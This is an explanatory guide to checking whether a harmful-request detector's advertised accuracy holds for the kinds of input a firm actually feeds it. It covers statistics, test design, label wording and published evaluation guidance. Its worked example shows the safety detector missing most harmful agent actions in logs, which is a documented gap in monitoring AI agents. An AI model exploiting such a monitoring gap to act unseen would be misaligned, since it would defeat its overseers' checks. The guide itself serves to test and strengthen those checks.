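priority = share of use × error rate × cost of an error

If an error rate is unknown, the reviewer can use 50%, the rate for a coin toss. Suppose the firm judges a mistake on an agent log to be five times as harmful as one in chat, because an agent may do the damage before anyone reads the log. Chat in other languages then scores 25 × 0.16 × 1 = 4, and agent logs score 15 × 0.5 × 5 = 37.5. The factor of five is a guess, but agent logs would still rank first without it, with 7.5 against 4.

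If the order of the gaps changes under equally reasonable guesses, the firm should test both gaps. It should also ask someone who knows the field to estimate how much harm a failure in each gap would cause. Requests about biological weapons might make up one in 100,000 of a chatbot's messages, so a ranking based mostly on share of use would put them last.

### Testing the agent logs

Fresh cases are ones the developer could not have used, such as logs the firm's agents produced after the detector's release. Two people should label each log without seeing the detector's output. A random sample would probably contain very few harmful actions, so the firm takes 100 harmless logs at random and has its staff produce 100 harmful ones in a closed test environment.

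The detector gets 110 of the 200 right, or 55%. The firm can calculate a 95% interval with Wilson's formula, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share correct, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96. The interval runs from about 48% to 62%. The estimate for the firm's overall use is then 78.6% + 0.15 × 55%, or about 86.9%.

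The more familiar formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives almost the same interval here but can fail badly on small samples. If a detector gets 20 out of 20 right, the formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, while Wilson's runs from 84% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found in simulations that Wilson and Bayesian intervals remained reliable on small test sets when intervals from the familiar formula did not.

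Accuracy also doesn't show which mistakes the detector makes. Suppose it caught 20 of the 100 harmful logs and passed 90 of the 100 harmless ones. A detector that caught 90 and passed 20 would also score 55%, but it would raise false alarms on 80 of the harmless logs. If only one log in 100 is harmful in real use, the first detector's accuracy on logs would be about 89%, even though it would miss four out of five harmful ones. The 86.9% therefore applies only to a mixture that is half harmful, like the tests, and the firm should record misses and false alarms separately for each subtype.

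### How many cases a test needs

For a margin of error d, the number of cases is roughly

n = 3.84 × p(1 − p) / d²

Accuracy of about 50% requires the most cases. At that level, a margin of error of 10 points requires about 100 cases, 7 points about 200, and 5 points nearly 400. Halving the margin requires four times as many cases.

The number of cases to test depends on the decision. If the firm had tested only 30 logs and the detector had got 16 right, the interval would have been 36% to 70%. That is very imprecise, but it would have been enough to show that the detector does worse on logs than on chat in other languages, where it gets 84% right. A decision that depends on telling 94% from 96% takes thousands of cases.

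The effect of each interval on the overall figure also depends on the share of use. The interval for the logs is about 7 points either way, which moves the overall figure by only about 1 point. The 84% for chat in other languages has a similar interval, 76% to 90%, but this chat makes up a quarter of use, so the overall figure moves by almost 2 points. After testing the logs, the firm would therefore learn more from another 200 prompts in other languages than from another 200 logs. It could draw a set number from each language (stratified sampling). Bean and colleagues recommend stratified or random sampling, and say that a small, well-designed set can support better conclusions than a larger one.

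These calculations assume that the cases are independent. Suppose instead that the 200 logs come from 20 tasks, with ten logs each, and that results within a task have a correlation of 0.3. The effective number of cases is

200 / (1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3) ≈ 54

and the interval widens to about 42–67%. Logs from 200 different tasks would be worth much more for the same labelling work.

The firm also has to choose what its accuracy figure should describe. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second is less certain because another sample might have been easier or harder. The firm needs the second, since it will never see those exact 200 logs again. Neither figure covers logs of a different kind, such as those from an agent the firm installs next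 year.

### False alarms and false reassurance

A reviewer can raise a false alarm by treating missing training data as proof of failure. It is more accurate to describe the model as untested on agent logs until someone has run a test.

A test can also raise a false alarm, because the 200 logs may contain harder cases than the seller's chat prompts. To check, the firm can rewrite the request behind each log as an ordinary chat message and run the detector again. If it gets 188 of the 200 right in chat and 110 in the logs, the format is probably the cause. If it gets 115 right in chat, the cases are hard in any format, or the labels are wrong. A badly set threshold is another possible cause, as with the deepfake detectors.

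Testing many subtypes can produce some failures by chance. If a reviewer tests 20 subtypes that are all fine, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Retesting each failed subtype on a new sample will remove most of these false alarms.

Easy test cases often give false reassurance. If every harmful log in the test records a file deletion and no harmless log does, a detector can score well just by looking for deletions. The test needs harmless logs that look alarming, such as one of an agent clearing out a temporary folder, and harmful logs that look routine.

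An average can also be falsely reassuring. Mukundan and colleagues warn against combining strong evidence on one point and serious weakness on another into a single risk score. The firm would let through most of the harmful actions its agents take, even though an overall accuracy of 86.9% may sound tolerable.

They also recommend setting the standard of evidence before the test where possible. For example, the firm might require the detector to catch at least 80% of harmful logs and wrongly flag no more than 5% of harmless ones. Otherwise, the firm may be tempted to decide that whatever result it gets is good enough.

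### Rewriting the label

Mukundan and colleagues set out four possible findings about a claim and a response to each:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| The claim has no defensible meaning | Reword or withdraw it |
| The meaning is clear but the evidence is insufficient | Get more evidence, narrow the use or hold off |
| The evidence supports a limited use | Allow only that use |
| The evidence contradicts the claim | Suspend the use, find out how far the problem extends and reconsider past decisions |

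Before the test, the agent logs belonged in the second row. They now belong in the fourth, and English chat belongs in the third. If the firm has already been screening agents with this detector, then under the fourth response it should also recheck the logs that the detector passed.

The old label was:

> Harmful request detector. 95% accurate.

A supported one would be:

> This model detects harmful requests in chat. In tests where half the prompts were harmful, it was correct on 96% of English prompts and 84% of prompts in ten other languages (listed below). It is unsuitable for agent logs because it missed 80 of 100 harmful ones.

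The 95% figure would still be too high if the label covered only chat. Without the logs, English makes up about 71% of the firm's use, and overall accuracy is 78.6 / 85, or about 92.5%.

A few rules help with the wording:

- Draw the boundary where users can see it. People know whether they are submitting an agent log, but not whether their prompt resembles a public dataset.
- Put the conditions in the same sentence as the number, so that nobody can quote one without the other by accident.
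- Keep "not tested on" separate from "fails on".
- Give the version and the test date somewhere close by.
- Don't list 40 exclusions. A label that nobody finishes reading is as misleading as a broad one.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a guide to experiments on how AI affects people's work, offers a useful example by pairing what each type of evidence can support with suitable wording. It advises against writing that AI "causes improvement in X" without defining the treatment, the quantity estimated and the study period.

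The product should also enforce the limits stated on its label. Mukundan and colleagues note that a restriction recorded only in technical documentation may have little effect on how people use an output. The seller could make the detector reject agent logs with an error message, which would stop even customers who never read the label.

The seller could instead add agent logs to the training data and keep the broad name. It would then need to retest the detector on new logs, preferably from another source, because it would have used the original 200 to guide the repair. If the detector had originally got 190 of the 200 right, the firm's overall accuracy would have been about 92.9%. The seller could then have kept the name despite the missing training data and corrected only the 95% figure.

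### Constraints on generality

*Constraints on Generality (COG)* proposes that every empirical psychology paper include a statement of which people, materials and procedures its findings should apply to, and why. A paper's methods section already describes the sample, such as students at one university, but researchers usually want to draw conclusions about a larger group. If they don't name that group, readers may assume it is everybody. The gap between the sample and the intended group is much the same as the gap between a model's training coverage and its claimed task.

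In one of the paper's examples, bridge players predicted better results than they got, although they remembered their past results accurately. The suggested statement is that the finding should extend to other games against regular opponents, but perhaps only to games that involve luck as well as skill. This separates what the researchers tested from what they expect, so if chess players turn out to be different, that shows a limit of the finding instead of embarrassing the researchers.

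The statement ends with a standard sentence saying that the authors have no reason to think the results depend on anything else. AI sellers shouldn't copy that sentence, because a company that has run no tests can truthfully say it has no reason to expect problems. Models also often fail because of details that nobody would have listed, such as the marks left by one hospital's scanner. It would be safer to write, "We have not tested anything else."

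Psychologists and model sellers also have different incentives. Psychologists compete for space in journals, and the proposal would have editors require the statement from everyone, so that papers with modest claims don't lose out to those with sweeping ones. A seller who narrows a label when rivals don't may lose customers to them. Large buyers could remove that disadvantage by requiring a coverage table from every bidder.

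### Guidance written for AI

Most guidance on AI evaluation compares a claim with a test. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) argues that a claim needs stronger evidence the further it is from what was measured. A poor test of a broad ability can still support a narrower claim. Their brief for policymakers, *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), reduces this to asking what someone claims, what they tested, and whether the two match.

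Their main example is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions. They conclude that a high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Claims about other sciences need more evidence, and claims about general reasoning are largely unsupported. This narrows the claim in the same way as changing "harmful requests" to "harmful requests in chat".

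They also warn that no single checklist can settle validity. Users of the framework have had to adapt it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses only three of the framework's five types of validity. It leaves out agreement with an established standard because no such standard exists for the abilities in question. It also leaves out the real-world impact of using the results because it examines whether claims are valid, not how they affect society.

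Governments have published similar advice. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that NIST's January 2026 draft guidance on automated benchmarks tells evaluators to qualify their claims and avoid applying results beyond their scope. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends defining the ability before testing, partly because a precise definition limits what anyone can claim from the results. It also recommends reading test questions by hand where possible and checking automatic scoring against human judgement. But it doesn't cover agent evaluations, refusal testing or the interpretation of results, so it offers limited help with the detector's worst gap.

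NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, tells authors in its checklist that their claims should reflect how far their results can be expected to generalise. This item is easy to satisfy formally. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) answers "Yes" to it, with one sentence of justification saying that the claims match the results. The answer may well be right, but a coverage table would help readers check it.

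The seven steps add the training record and the user's own mixture of cases. A firm that can afford to test a large random sample of everything it does has almost no need for the training record, because the test shows how well the detector works. Most firms can't afford that, and they can use the record to decide where to look first and which test data to distrust. The seller can also use it to help decide whether to collect new data.

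### What a review costs

Filling in the table may take an afternoon if the training record is public. Labelling takes much more work than that or running the detector. If two people each spend ten minutes on each of 200 logs, they need about 67 hours in total. Testing the other languages also requires people who speak them.

A firm can save money by testing 30 logs first and continuing only if the result is unclear. It should set the stopping rule beforehand, because checking after every few cases and stopping when convenient makes errors more likely. A firm without agents can skip the logs.

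Buyers can also do some of the work. Mukundan and colleagues propose that providers supply evidence of a system's abilities and known limits, and that deployers justify its use locally. The seller could pay once for a good test in ten languages, and each buyer could weight the results by how much it uses each language. A shared test wouldn't cover everything, since one firm's agent logs may look nothing like another's.

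For a cheap tool with harmless errors, even an afternoon of checking may be too much. Reviewers may also fill in the table as a formality. Mukundan and colleagues say that a completed template alone provides no assurance, and that their own scheme still needs testing. The same is true of these seven steps, and one useful test would be whether two reviewers given the same product reach the same verdict.

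### When the developer discloses nothing

If the seller won't describe its training data, the reviewer writes "unknown" in that column and continues. The firm can still use the accuracy bounds to work out the range of overall accuracy consistent with the seller's tests. If the seller won't describe its tests either, the accuracy column is also blank, and the range is 0% to 100%.

The firm should then ask for something easier to disclose than the data itself, such as the table of broad training shares described earlier, and look for clues in public records. If the seller doesn't answer, its claim lacks the support that disclosure could have given, but the silence isn't evidence of a gap in the training data.

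If the firm has no record to guide the ranking, it can start with a random sample of its own material. A sample of 300 would include about 45 agent logs, which could reveal a failure as large as the detector's if enough of them are harmful. The firm can then test more cases of whichever subtype looks worst.

A test of the claim should avoid public test sets, since an undisclosed training set may contain them. Private test cases are safer, provided that the seller doesn't keep what customers submit during a trial. Customers can also look to independent testing on hidden data. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that NIST began such a programme in July 2026, which will at first focus on models that process both images and text.

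Without a training record, the firm can report that the detector missed 80 of 100 harmful agent logs, which is enough to reject it for that use, but not that the seller left agent logs out of the training data. The data may have included them, but with bad labels or too few harmful examples, in which case just adding more logs might not fix the detector.
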